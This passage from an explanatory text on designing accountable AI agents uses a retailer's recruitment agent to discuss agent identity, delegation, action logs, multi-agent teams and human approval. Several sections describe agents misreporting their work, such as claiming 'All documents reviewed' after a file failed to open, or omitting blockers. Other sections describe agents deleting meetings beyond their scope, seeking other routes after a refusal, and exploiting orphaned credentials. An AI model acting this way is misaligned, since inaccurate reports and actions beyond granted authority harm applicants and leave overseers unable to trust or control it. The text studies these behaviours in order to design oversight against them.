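| Conflict | Accountability (reconstructing every rejection) against privacy (holding as little personal data as possible) |
| Options | Keep everything for three years; keep only decisions; delete application text after six months |
| Participants | Two applicants' representatives, a recruiter, the data protection officer, the software company |
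| Decision | Delete application text after six months and keep the action log for three years |
| Reason | 25,000 fewer applications on file, with full evidence for 38 of 40 complaints |
| Accepted loss | Incomplete evidence for two complaints a year |
| Dissent | One applicants' representative wanted 12 months |
| Signatory | The head of recruitment, by name |
| Review | In one year, or after the third late complaint |

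Spiekermann and Winkler want named executives to endorse such priorities openly and not impose them without the true consent of the stakeholder representatives. The dissent field shows whether the executives obtained that consent. The decision becomes another requirement, with a deletion report as evidence.

### Are principles too contested to engineer?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that agreement on principles achieves much. At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI by then, and many resembled the principles of medical ethics. But AI developers had nothing comparable to medicine's shared aim of helping the patient, centuries of professional norms, sanctions for negligence or proven methods for putting principles into practice.

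More fundamentally, Mittelstadt argues that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several reasonable but incompatible meanings. People can agree on the word because nobody has yet had to choose a meaning. Each step towards a practical requirement involves a new choice and needs its own justification. For example, the retailer and a trade union may both support transparency, but the union may want applicants to see the weight of every criterion, while the retailer may refuse to reveal the weights in case people tailor their CVs to them. Their agreement on transparency therefore does not justify T2.

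Thresholds can hide political choices too. With a threshold of 95%, about 43 of the 850 people who ask for a reason each year could receive a false one, and the threshold does not show who decided this was acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such choices in any performance test: which measures to use, how to balance them, which data to test on and where to set the threshold. They expect the European standards to leave the main choices to providers, and eventually to the authorities that enforce the law.

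One reply is that companies make these choices whether or not they write them down. A retailer without T2 still sends some false reasons, but nobody knows how many. Once the retailer writes down 95%, the union can argue for 99%. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) similarly defends technical standards because they turn abstract values into requirements and tests that others can audit and reproduce.

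Supporters of IEEE 7000 can also reply that the standard is less ambitious than Mittelstadt's objection implies. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, the process does not prescribe what is ethical and cannot guarantee an ethical system, since the result depends on the people who use the process. Mittelstadt does not claim that translation is impossible. In a summary of his paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute endorses his view that AI ethics is a process rather than a problem to solve.

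These replies answer the objection that engineering must hide disagreement, but they don't settle who should decide. In the telemedicine case, the chief executive chose the order of the values against the researchers' advice. Applicants have even less power over a retailer, because they can't expect to find the same job with another employer. They can use a recorded dissent to argue their case to a regulator or a court, but they can't veto the retailer's decision.

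### Trials with teams

Mittelstadt described a lack of proven methods two years before IEEE 7000 appeared, so whether that is still true depends partly on later research. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) tested the three ethical questions with 71 master's students, who each worked on a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine system. The students first drew up a product roadmap, a conventional plan of features based on technology, competitors and customer needs. After six hours of teaching on ethical theories, they analysed the same product again using the three questions. The telemedicine students worked in 18 teams, which gave 54 sets of results.

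| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | New ideas from the ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas that involve a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The gap is large, and the researchers did not recount ideas that had already appeared in the roadmap. But every student did the roadmap first, so practice and extra time may have helped with the second task. Unlike the roadmap task, the ethical questions also asked directly about harms. A plain instruction to list ten things that could go wrong might have closed much of the gap. Even with the ethical questions, only 1.1% of the value ideas concerned the environment.

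Utilitarianism produced the most value ideas, 9.3 on average, compared with 5.9 for virtue ethics and 2.5 for duty ethics. The ideas from virtue and duty ethics were more original, which is a reason to keep all three questions.

There is less experience with companies. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, expected the method to change 80–85% of how one designs a system and would "definitely use it again". They also found that managers resist changing a product's purpose once they have set it, and that applying the method to an existing system takes heavy investment.

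*When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026) tested a later stage, though in a project to modernise old software and without an ethical aim. After workshops to share viewpoints, stakeholders rated the resulting requirements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no more than chance), was 0.94 on whether the requirements were understandable and 0.90 on whether they were correct, but only 0.45 on which system functions they corresponded to. A team could therefore agree that T2 is clear and correct and still disagree about which component has to carry it out. The team has to settle this before anyone starts to build in order to fill in the control column of the traceability table.

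## Accountability: owners, delegated authority and records

If the recruitment agent wrongly rejects a qualified accountant, the retailer has to establish who or what made the decision, on whose authority and with which data, and who must put it right. The design therefore has to give each agent a named owner, a unique identity and authority that comes from a person and expires, and it has to log what people and agents did. Without these, the retailer can't answer those questions about a particular rejection, even if it has a policy stating that "management is accountable for AI".

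### A named owner

The owner is a person who is responsible for the agent's actions and has the power to stop it. "The recruitment team" is a poor choice, because each member can reasonably assume a colleague is watching the agent. The recruitment agent needs two owners, because a software company and a retailer both control it. The software company's product manager is responsible for the agent's tools, instructions and tests. The retailer's head of recruitment is responsible for the job requirements, the cut-off score and the staff who review drafts. Either owner can suspend the agent without asking the other.

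Owners change jobs, so a register of agents should also name a deputy and a date by which the owner must confirm the entry. If nobody confirms it, the agent stops. Without this rule, the retailer could find in autumn that an agent whose owner left in spring still has access to the applicant database. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that agents may find orphaned credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system but no longer have an owner) and use them to gain more access. The committee that approves an agent's release can't replace the owner, because somebody has to answer for the agent every day afterwards.

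### From recruiter to calendar

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The agent can then act on the recruiter's behalf under its own identity. The usual method is a token, a small signed file that specifies the agent, the person it acts for, the permitted actions, the service that may accept the token and its expiry time. The retailer's authorisation server issues the token, and the calendar or database checks it before carrying out a request.

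Suppose a recruiter tells the recruitment agent on Monday to fill an accountant's post. The agent's token covers only that post, allows up to five interviews and expires on Friday at 18:00. To book the first interview, the agent calls a separate scheduling agent. The recruitment agent keeps its own token, and the server issues the scheduling agent a narrower one, which lets it create one calendar entry for one candidate within the next ten minutes. The second token lists the recruiter and both agents, so the calendar can record the whole chain of delegation.

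Now suppose the scheduling agent finds no free slot and tries to delete the interviewer's meeting with an employee who is returning from sick leave. The result depends on how the retailer set up the chain:

| Link | Separate identities | Everyone uses the recruiter's password |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter to recruitment agent | The agent gets limited authority for one post until Friday | The agent can do everything the recruiter can, until the recruiter changes the password |
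| Recruitment agent to scheduling agent | The authority shrinks to one new entry | The full access passes on, and nothing records that the work changed hands |
| Scheduling agent to calendar | The calendar refuses the deletion and logs which agent tried it | The calendar deletes the meeting and records the recruiter as the person who did it |

Sharing the password removes the recruiter's limits at the first link, before anything has gone wrong. By the last link, neither the recruiter nor the retailer can prove that the agent, rather than the recruiter, deleted the meeting. The same happens if the agent runs on the recruiter's laptop under the recruiter's login, even though nobody has given the agent a password. NIST acknowledges that this arrangement is convenient but warns that it lets the agent impersonate the user and act with broad access.

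As NIST explains, a shared, fixed key does not prove identity, so any program that obtains it can use it. A stolen token may work until it expires, unless the service also requires proof that the sender holds a matching secret key. The Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession protocol adds this check.

An agent can have valid delegation tokens and still take the wrong action. If a retailer's agent books interviews with the wrong five candidates, the tokens establish that the recruiter delegated the booking, but the retailer needs other records to find out why the agent chose those people.

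### NIST's concept paper and what followed

Most of these techniques existed before AI agents, and NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, wants to demonstrate how to apply them to agents. On 5 February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project on identifying agents, authorising them, delegating a user's access to them, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data came from.

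Booth and colleagues list standards the project could use. The Model Context Protocol already uses OAuth, a standard for granting limited access through tokens, for authorisation. SPIFFE gives running programs a cryptographic identity. SCIM automates creating and removing accounts across systems, which would help when an owner leaves or a company retires an agent.

Much of the paper consists of questions, including whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how a company can set minimum permissions when it can't fully predict what the agent will need. The paper also raises non-repudiation, which means nobody can credibly deny an action or its authorisation. For the recruitment agent, that would require a reliable link from a calendar entry back to the recruiter.

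One of the suggested uses is an office agent that manages calendars, so the results should apply to the retailer's case. But the first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which would rule out a candidate's personal agent.

Galluzzo (2026) said in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November, that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The centre has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, where it will continuously release material and take feedback. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* describes these steps; its title uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". A draft project description is still to come, and the practical guide that the paper promised would follow later.

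NIST reports in its post on the comments that companies and identity vendors agree that agents should have their own identities. Work is less advanced for consumers, who often give an agent their own password, so a company can't tell whether the customer or the agent placed an order. A company building an agent today can use the existing standards, but it has no finished NIST guide to cite.

### What the action log has to contain

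An action log is a record of each action an agent takes, the authority for it, the data used and the result. Software that the agent cannot alter keeps the log. In the recruitment agent, the program that carries out tool calls writes the log, and the language model is never allowed to edit or delete an entry.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but leaves most of the content of those records open (European Commission, *Article 12*). The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications (unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose), monitor the product after its release and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. One of those fields identifies the people who verified a match,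 and records of recruiters' decisions should likewise identify who made them.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, suggests that a log entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. It also requires links between entries where managing a risk depends on them. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association for electrical engineering, adds that logs must capture errors and how the system responded, including retries and escalation to a person.

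The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the ISO text and connects it to the Act. The May 2026 version of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability for Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let the provider or an authority verify that the system matched the released version and stayed within its intended purpose. An applicant who wants to know why they were rejected needs more than that. Neither the ISO draft's list of components nor VDE's summary mentions the authority behind an action, so the designer has to add it.

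The table combines these sources into one set of fields for the recruitment agent:

| Field | What it records | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date, time and time zone | ISO/IEC 24970 draft |
| Actor | A named person, a particular agent or ordinary software | ISO/IEC 24970 draft, made more specific |
| Authority | Token number, the person who delegated, limits and expiry | Added for delegation |
| Version | Model, instructions and tools in use | prEN 18229-1 definition of traceability |
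| Action | The exact tool call or human decision | ISO/IEC 24970 draft |
| Data | Which documents, in which version | ISO/IEC 24970 draft |
| Result | Success, refusal or error, and any retry or escalation | VDE's summary of the draft |
| Link | Run number and the entry that led to this one | ISO/IEC 24970 draft |
| Stated reason | The agent's explanation, labelled as the agent's | Added |
| Human review | Who decided, what they opened and for how long | Adapted from Article 12 |

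The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's draft requires them to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A lost job counts as irreversible harm, which supports the retailer's decision to keep the action log for three years. Since the retailer deletes the text of applications after six months, the log's data field should hold a hash, a short code computed from the file. If an applicant complains after a year and still has the original, the retailer can use the hash to check whether the agent received the same document.

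### Reconstructing a disputed rejection

Two months after a rejection, an applicant complains. The post required an accounting licence, and the applicant had attached one. The head of recruitment opens the log for application 3127, in which all details are assumptions:

| Time | Actor | Authority | Action and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Recruitment agent | Token 51, from the recruiter | Fetch application: form received, licence certificate failed to open |
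| 09:02:14 | Recruitment agent | Token 51 | Fetch job requirements: licence compulsory |
| 09:02:31 | Recruitment agent | Token 51 | Save score of 48; stated reason: "no licence" |
| 09:02:33 | Recruitment agent | Token 51 | Fetch cut-off score: 60 |
| 09:02:35 | Recruitment agent | Token 51 | Fetch rejection template |
| 09:02:41 | Recruitment agent | Token 51 | Save draft rejection |
| 14:20:05 | Recruiter | Own account | Open draft |
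| 14:20:09 | Recruiter | Own account | Send rejection |

The first entry contains the likely cause. The certificate would not open, and the agent scored the applicant as if there were no certificate. Its instructions were to ask a recruiter in such cases, but the log contains no request. Under CEN's draft, an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a good logging system would have flagged the missing request.

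A likely cause still needs testing, so the software company repairs the file and reruns the scoring with the same versions of the model and instructions. It does this 20 times because a single run could give an unusual result. All 20 scores are above 60, so the agent would have proposed an interview if the certificate had been readable.

The recruiter sent the rejection after four seconds, without opening the application. If the log had recorded only "rejected by recruiter", the recruiter would have taken all the blame for a fault that began in the software. Because the log holds the full record, the product manager has to make the agent stop when a document fails to open, and the head of recruitment has to reopen the application and find out why reviews are so short. A search for the same error finds 46 other applicants, none of whom had complained.

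### Why the agent's own report is not enough

At the end of the run, the agent in this example reported: "All documents reviewed. The candidate has no licence." A language model writes such a report from the text in its context, and nothing ensures that the report mentions the failed file, even if it sounds careful.

New models are not necessarily better at reporting problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem as "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, but an employer that runs the same model in other software can't assume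 that the software includes them.

The agent's reports are still useful if software compares them with the log. If the agent says it reviewed all the documents but the log records that one failed to open, that is a reason to stop the draft before a recruiter sees it. The re-run was necessary because the log records what the agent fetched and saved, but not how the model arrived at a score of 48.

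### When several agents share the work

An agent can also notice a fault and leave it to another agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not contact one another directly. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five of Anthropic's Claude models.

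In the first task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose which one to miss.

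The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than those of single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for one agent, or for a team on another task, therefore does little to predict how a new team will behave.

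The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. They had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams tended to do less of all three. Statistically, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap in the sepsis task, but only 16% in the news task, where the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the 84% may partly reflect other differences between the runs.

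They also tried several changes to the team. The table gives the estimated gain in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Manager writes a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Name one coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
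| Use a single agent instead | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The effect of naming a safety lead varied widely around the average. In the sepsis task, it raised the score by 79 points with Mythos Preview but made almost no difference with Opus 4.1. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review one another's work. Unlike an ordinary coder, the lead was responsible for the whole program and had permission to change any part of it.

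In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent's, though another language model did the scoring. All the models came from one company, and the two programming tasks were designed with conflicting goals, so these effects may differ in size in ordinary business software.

Even so, the software company has good reason to try a safety lead in the three-agent version of the recruitment agent. In that version, the writing agent treated a provisional list as final and sent 135 rejections. A safety lead could check that the list is final before any letter goes out. Letting it change everything, as in the experiment, would conflict with limited access. The power to hold a batch of letters might be enough, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test such a limited role. A safety lead also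 cannot replace the human owner, because an applicant cannot hold a program to account.

### Between the company and its suppliers

Air Canada once tried to treat its chatbot as the party responsible for wrong advice given to a customer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

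In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that a customer has no duty to check one against the other. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

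The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It concerned a wrong answer rather than an action, and it did not settle what a chatbot's supplier might owe the airline. But its reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that sends a rejection in the retailer's name.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a later American case against a software supplier, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed part of the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants as well. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but they mean that a supplier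 can't count on the employer being the only defendant.

A contract between the retailer and the software company can settle who pays in the end, but it can't take away an applicant's claim against either of them. Its more practical use is to make sure that the evidence exists. Article 25 of the EU AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its components on the information and technical access it needs. For the disputed rejection, the agreements might divide the work like this:

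| Organisation | Evidence it keeps | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Model versions and dates of changes | Announce a new version 30 days ahead |
| Software company | Tool calls, instructions and test results | Supply the records within five working days and repeat the scoring |
| Supplier of the scheduling agent | Requests received and calendar changes | Log the recruiter's token and refuse requests without one |
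| Retailer | Delegations, job requirements and human decisions | Answer the applicant and correct the decision |

The applicant deals only with the retailer, which collects the rest. All four should store the same run number with their records. Otherwise, the scheduling supplier may have a complete record of a deleted meeting that nobody can match to the recruiter's original request.

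## Human oversight: which actions need approval

In the disputed rejection, the recruiter sent the letter after four seconds, without opening the application. Officially a person made the decision, but nobody had checked the agent's work. Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, approve, watch, correct or stop what an agent does. Recruiters have limited time, so a designer has to choose which actions they should review and give them a realistic chance of finding a mistake.

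### Four levels of involvement

- Approval before an action: the agent prepares the action, and software holds it until a person agrees.
- Live monitoring with a stop: the agent acts while a person watches and can halt it. Software can also do the watching and alert a person when something looks wrong.
- Review afterwards: a person checks all or some of the completed actions and corrects the errors.
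- No review: the company relies on software limits and the action log.

Products often combine several forms of oversight. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back so that a person can change its details. A recruiter who disagrees with one sentence in a rejection letter needs this option, because a yes-or-no prompt would only let them send the letter as written or not send it.

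*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts the checks in a fixed order. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. In the recruitment agent, recruiters would never see a request to search the web for a candidate, because the software would already have blocked it.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time they would have. The first line that fits an action applies:

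1. An error would do little harm: no review.
2. An error would do more harm, and nobody could undo it: approval before the action. If there is no time for approval, the agent may not act.
3. Someone could contain the harm, but only within minutes: live monitoring with a stop.
4. Someone could still undo the harm days later: review afterwards, within that period.

| Action | Consequence of an error | Oversight |
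|---|---|---|
| Read the job requirements | Little harm | None |
| Reject a candidate | The candidate loses the job for good | Approval |
| Book 200 interviews for Christmas jobs | A wrong address reaches more people every minute | Live monitoring |
| Book one interview | A recruiter can correct it the next day | Daily review |

Live monitoring works only if a person can react faster than the harm spreads. Suppose the agent books an interview every two seconds, and a recruiter needs 90 seconds to notice that it is sending the wrong address and press stop. By then, 45 candidates have received the wrong address. An automatic pause after every 20 bookings would limit the damage more reliably than depending on the recruiter's attention.

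A designer can also delay an approved action so that people have time to cancel it. If the email tool holds every approved rejection for three working days, a recruiter who discovers a fault on Tuesday can still withdraw the rejections approved on Monday.

### Article 14 and draft ISO/IEC 42105 in design terms

VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that, under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider either builds oversight measures into a high-risk system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 also lists what the overseers must be able to do. The right-hand column shows how the software company and the retailer might make this possible.

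| Ability under Article 14 | Possible design |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | The screen lists known weaknesses, such as foreign degrees, and marks documents that failed to open |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily | The retailer plants known errors among the drafts and tells recruiters how many they caught |
| Interpret the output correctly | Each part of the score links to the relevant passage in the CV |
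| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Recruiters can ignore a score, change it or reopen a rejected application |
| Stop the system safely | A stop button holds all waiting letters and lists half-finished bookings |

The draft European standard for this article, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Its table of contents, which the German standards body DIN published with the draft, groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It also lists separate clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases where it is technically impossible for people to intervene in real time. Designers can already use these headings as a list of questions, but their wording may change.

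ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, applies throughout an AI system's life cycle. It extends ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification that covers observing the system's state, transferring control and the resources this requires, handling uncertainty during the transfer, and testing these arrangements.

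For the recruitment agent, the software company would have to identify the exact steps at which a recruiter can take over, then decide what the agent does while it waits for the recruiter. If the agent asks about an unreadable certificate on Friday evening, it could hold the application until Monday, but the last interview slot might go to someone else. The company could avoid this drawback of transferring control by having the agent reserve the slot until the recruiter answers.

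### What a reviewer must see

A request for approval can look harmless when the problem arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so an approval prompt that shows only the final step gives the user no reason to refuse.

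The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Adds the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Adds the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
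| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. It is less certain that organising the information better helps. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Recruiters may also do worse than these volunteers, for whom half the requests were unsafe. If only 2% of the agent's rejections are wrong, a recruiter has far less reason to stay suspicious.

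The best approval screen quoted the user's original restriction, showed the exact action and recipient, stated the combined effect of the earlier steps, and linked each claim to the record that supported it. For a rejection, the screen would show the job requirement in the retailer's own words, the finished letter, the evidence for each part of the score, and any document the agent could not read. These facts should come from the action log because the agent's summary may omit the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action, so the screen might add "You can withdraw this letter until Thursday".

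According to the same study of software practitioners, agents look for another route after someone denies them permission. If a recruiter refuses to approve an applicant's rejection, the software should therefore block every way of rejecting that applicant until the recruiter reopens the case. Blocking only the rejection email would leave the agent free to change the applicant's status in the database.

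### Reviewing 8,500 rejections

Reviewers need time to read even a well-designed screen. The retailer could have them review every proposed rejection quickly, or concentrate on the borderline cases, where the score is just below the cut-off, and add a random sample of the rest. Suppose that 1,200 of the 8,500 rejections are borderline, that the sample covers 5% of the other 7,300, and that 170 of the 8,500 are wrong. All the figures in the table rest on assumptions.

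| | Full review | Targeted review |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections reviewed | 8,500 | 1,200 borderline + 365 sampled |
| Time per rejection | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Total time per year | About 567 hours | About 157 hours |
| Share of errors a reviewer detects | 60% | 80% |
| Errors caught if 70% are borderline | 102 | 97 |
| Errors caught if 30% are borderline | 102 | 46 |

If 70% of the errors are borderline, 119 are in borderline cases and 51 are elsewhere. Under targeted review, reviewers see the 119 and about 2.6 of the 51, which are in the sample. They catch 80% of these 121.6 errors, or about 97, which is nearly as many as full review catches, in 28% of the time. If only 30% are borderline, most of the errors are in applications that no one opens, and targeted review catches fewer than half as many as full review.

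The less favourable case is quite plausible. The accountant whose licence certificate would not open scored 48 against a cut-off of 60. If "borderline" means 50 to 59, no recruiter would have looked at that application unless it was in the sample. Faults in reading documents tend to produce very low scores, so the rejection looks obvious.

Reviewing only the borderline cases can't reveal this. Recruiters would find about 95 errors there in the first scenario and 41 in the second, and the retailer might conclude from the lower number that the agent had improved. The random sample of the 7,300 rejections outside the borderline group would turn up about two errors in the first scenario and five in the second. The sample covers one rejection in 20 and reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, so each error found represents about 25. Five errors therefore suggest about 125 wrong rejections among the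 7,300.

These numbers are so small that a sample expected to contain five detected errors would contain two or fewer about one year in seven. A 20% sample would contain about eight or 19, which are easier to tell apart, but reviewing it would take another 110 hours. The retailer could use the larger sample in the first year and reduce it later. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) proposes a stricter test for dropping review altogether. It requires about 3/*q* checks without an error, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If *q* is one wrong rejection in 200, the test would require 600 checks without an error.

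Besides looking for borderline scores, a company can choose cases by ranking them on a calculated measure of bias, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) did with hiring decisions. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%. But a ranking designed to find bias could easily miss an unreadable certificate, so the retailer would still need the random sample.

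Targeted review also leaves 6,935 rejections unexamined by any recruiter, which breaks the approval rule. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Nannini and colleagues list this article among the rules that apply to recruitment agents. Releasing all 6,935 letters with one click would hardly count as human judgement. A recruiter could instead spend one minute on each rejection, which would bring the total to about 272 hours. One minute may be enough to notice an unread document, but the retailer should test that before relying on it.

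### Automation bias and approval fatigue

The detection rates of 60% and 80% may be optimistic, because people often accept what a machine suggests. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants that relying on the second system could lead them to discriminate. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

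Recruiters can still improve on an AI's choices in other circumstances. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that on a real recruitment platform, recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. Those recruiters searched for candidates themselves, whereas Gaudeul and colleagues' participants saw the AI's grades beside the applicants. This suggests having recruiters judge some applications before they see the agent's score.

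Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them, which users develop after seeing too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. Because the reports cover only problems, they do not show how often approval works.

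Reducing the number of approval requests may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance for which actions the agent could take, which it had to ask about and which it could never take.

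| | Decide every action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of unrequested actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of all unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People with standing rules saw fewer requests but blocked the least. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of what the agent proposed. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group. The sessions also averaged about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after months of approvals. But people who decided every action still approved two in five of the actions they hadn't requested, so fatigue can't fully explain these approvals.

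*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 software developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The average number of proposed code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the load on each reviewer also doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

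With less human review, the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. Automated review may have caught the faults, or much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary. But the researchers warn that reverts miss many defects and maintenance problems, so the result rules out only a sudden drop in quality. It supports lighter human review where faults soon become visible and developers can undo them. It gives little support for lighter review of rejections, because a wrongly rejected applicant leaves the process and nobody at the retailer notices the mistake.

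More review can make a system less safe if it exhausts the reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model in which reviewers tire as requests accumulate, but it did not test the prediction on people. The retailer can measure the effect by planting applications with known errors at the start and end of a shift and comparing the detection rates. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so these rates are upper limits.

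Counting how often recruiters overrule the agent is a poor substitute for this test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to make worse hires. The paper also recommends comparing reviewers who see the AI's prediction with reviewers who don't, and recording how often each group corrects a real error.

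### Do reviewers just take the blame?

Critics object that a human reviewer may protect the company more than the applicant, because the reviewer has too little time or information to prevent a failure but is the obvious person to blame afterwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

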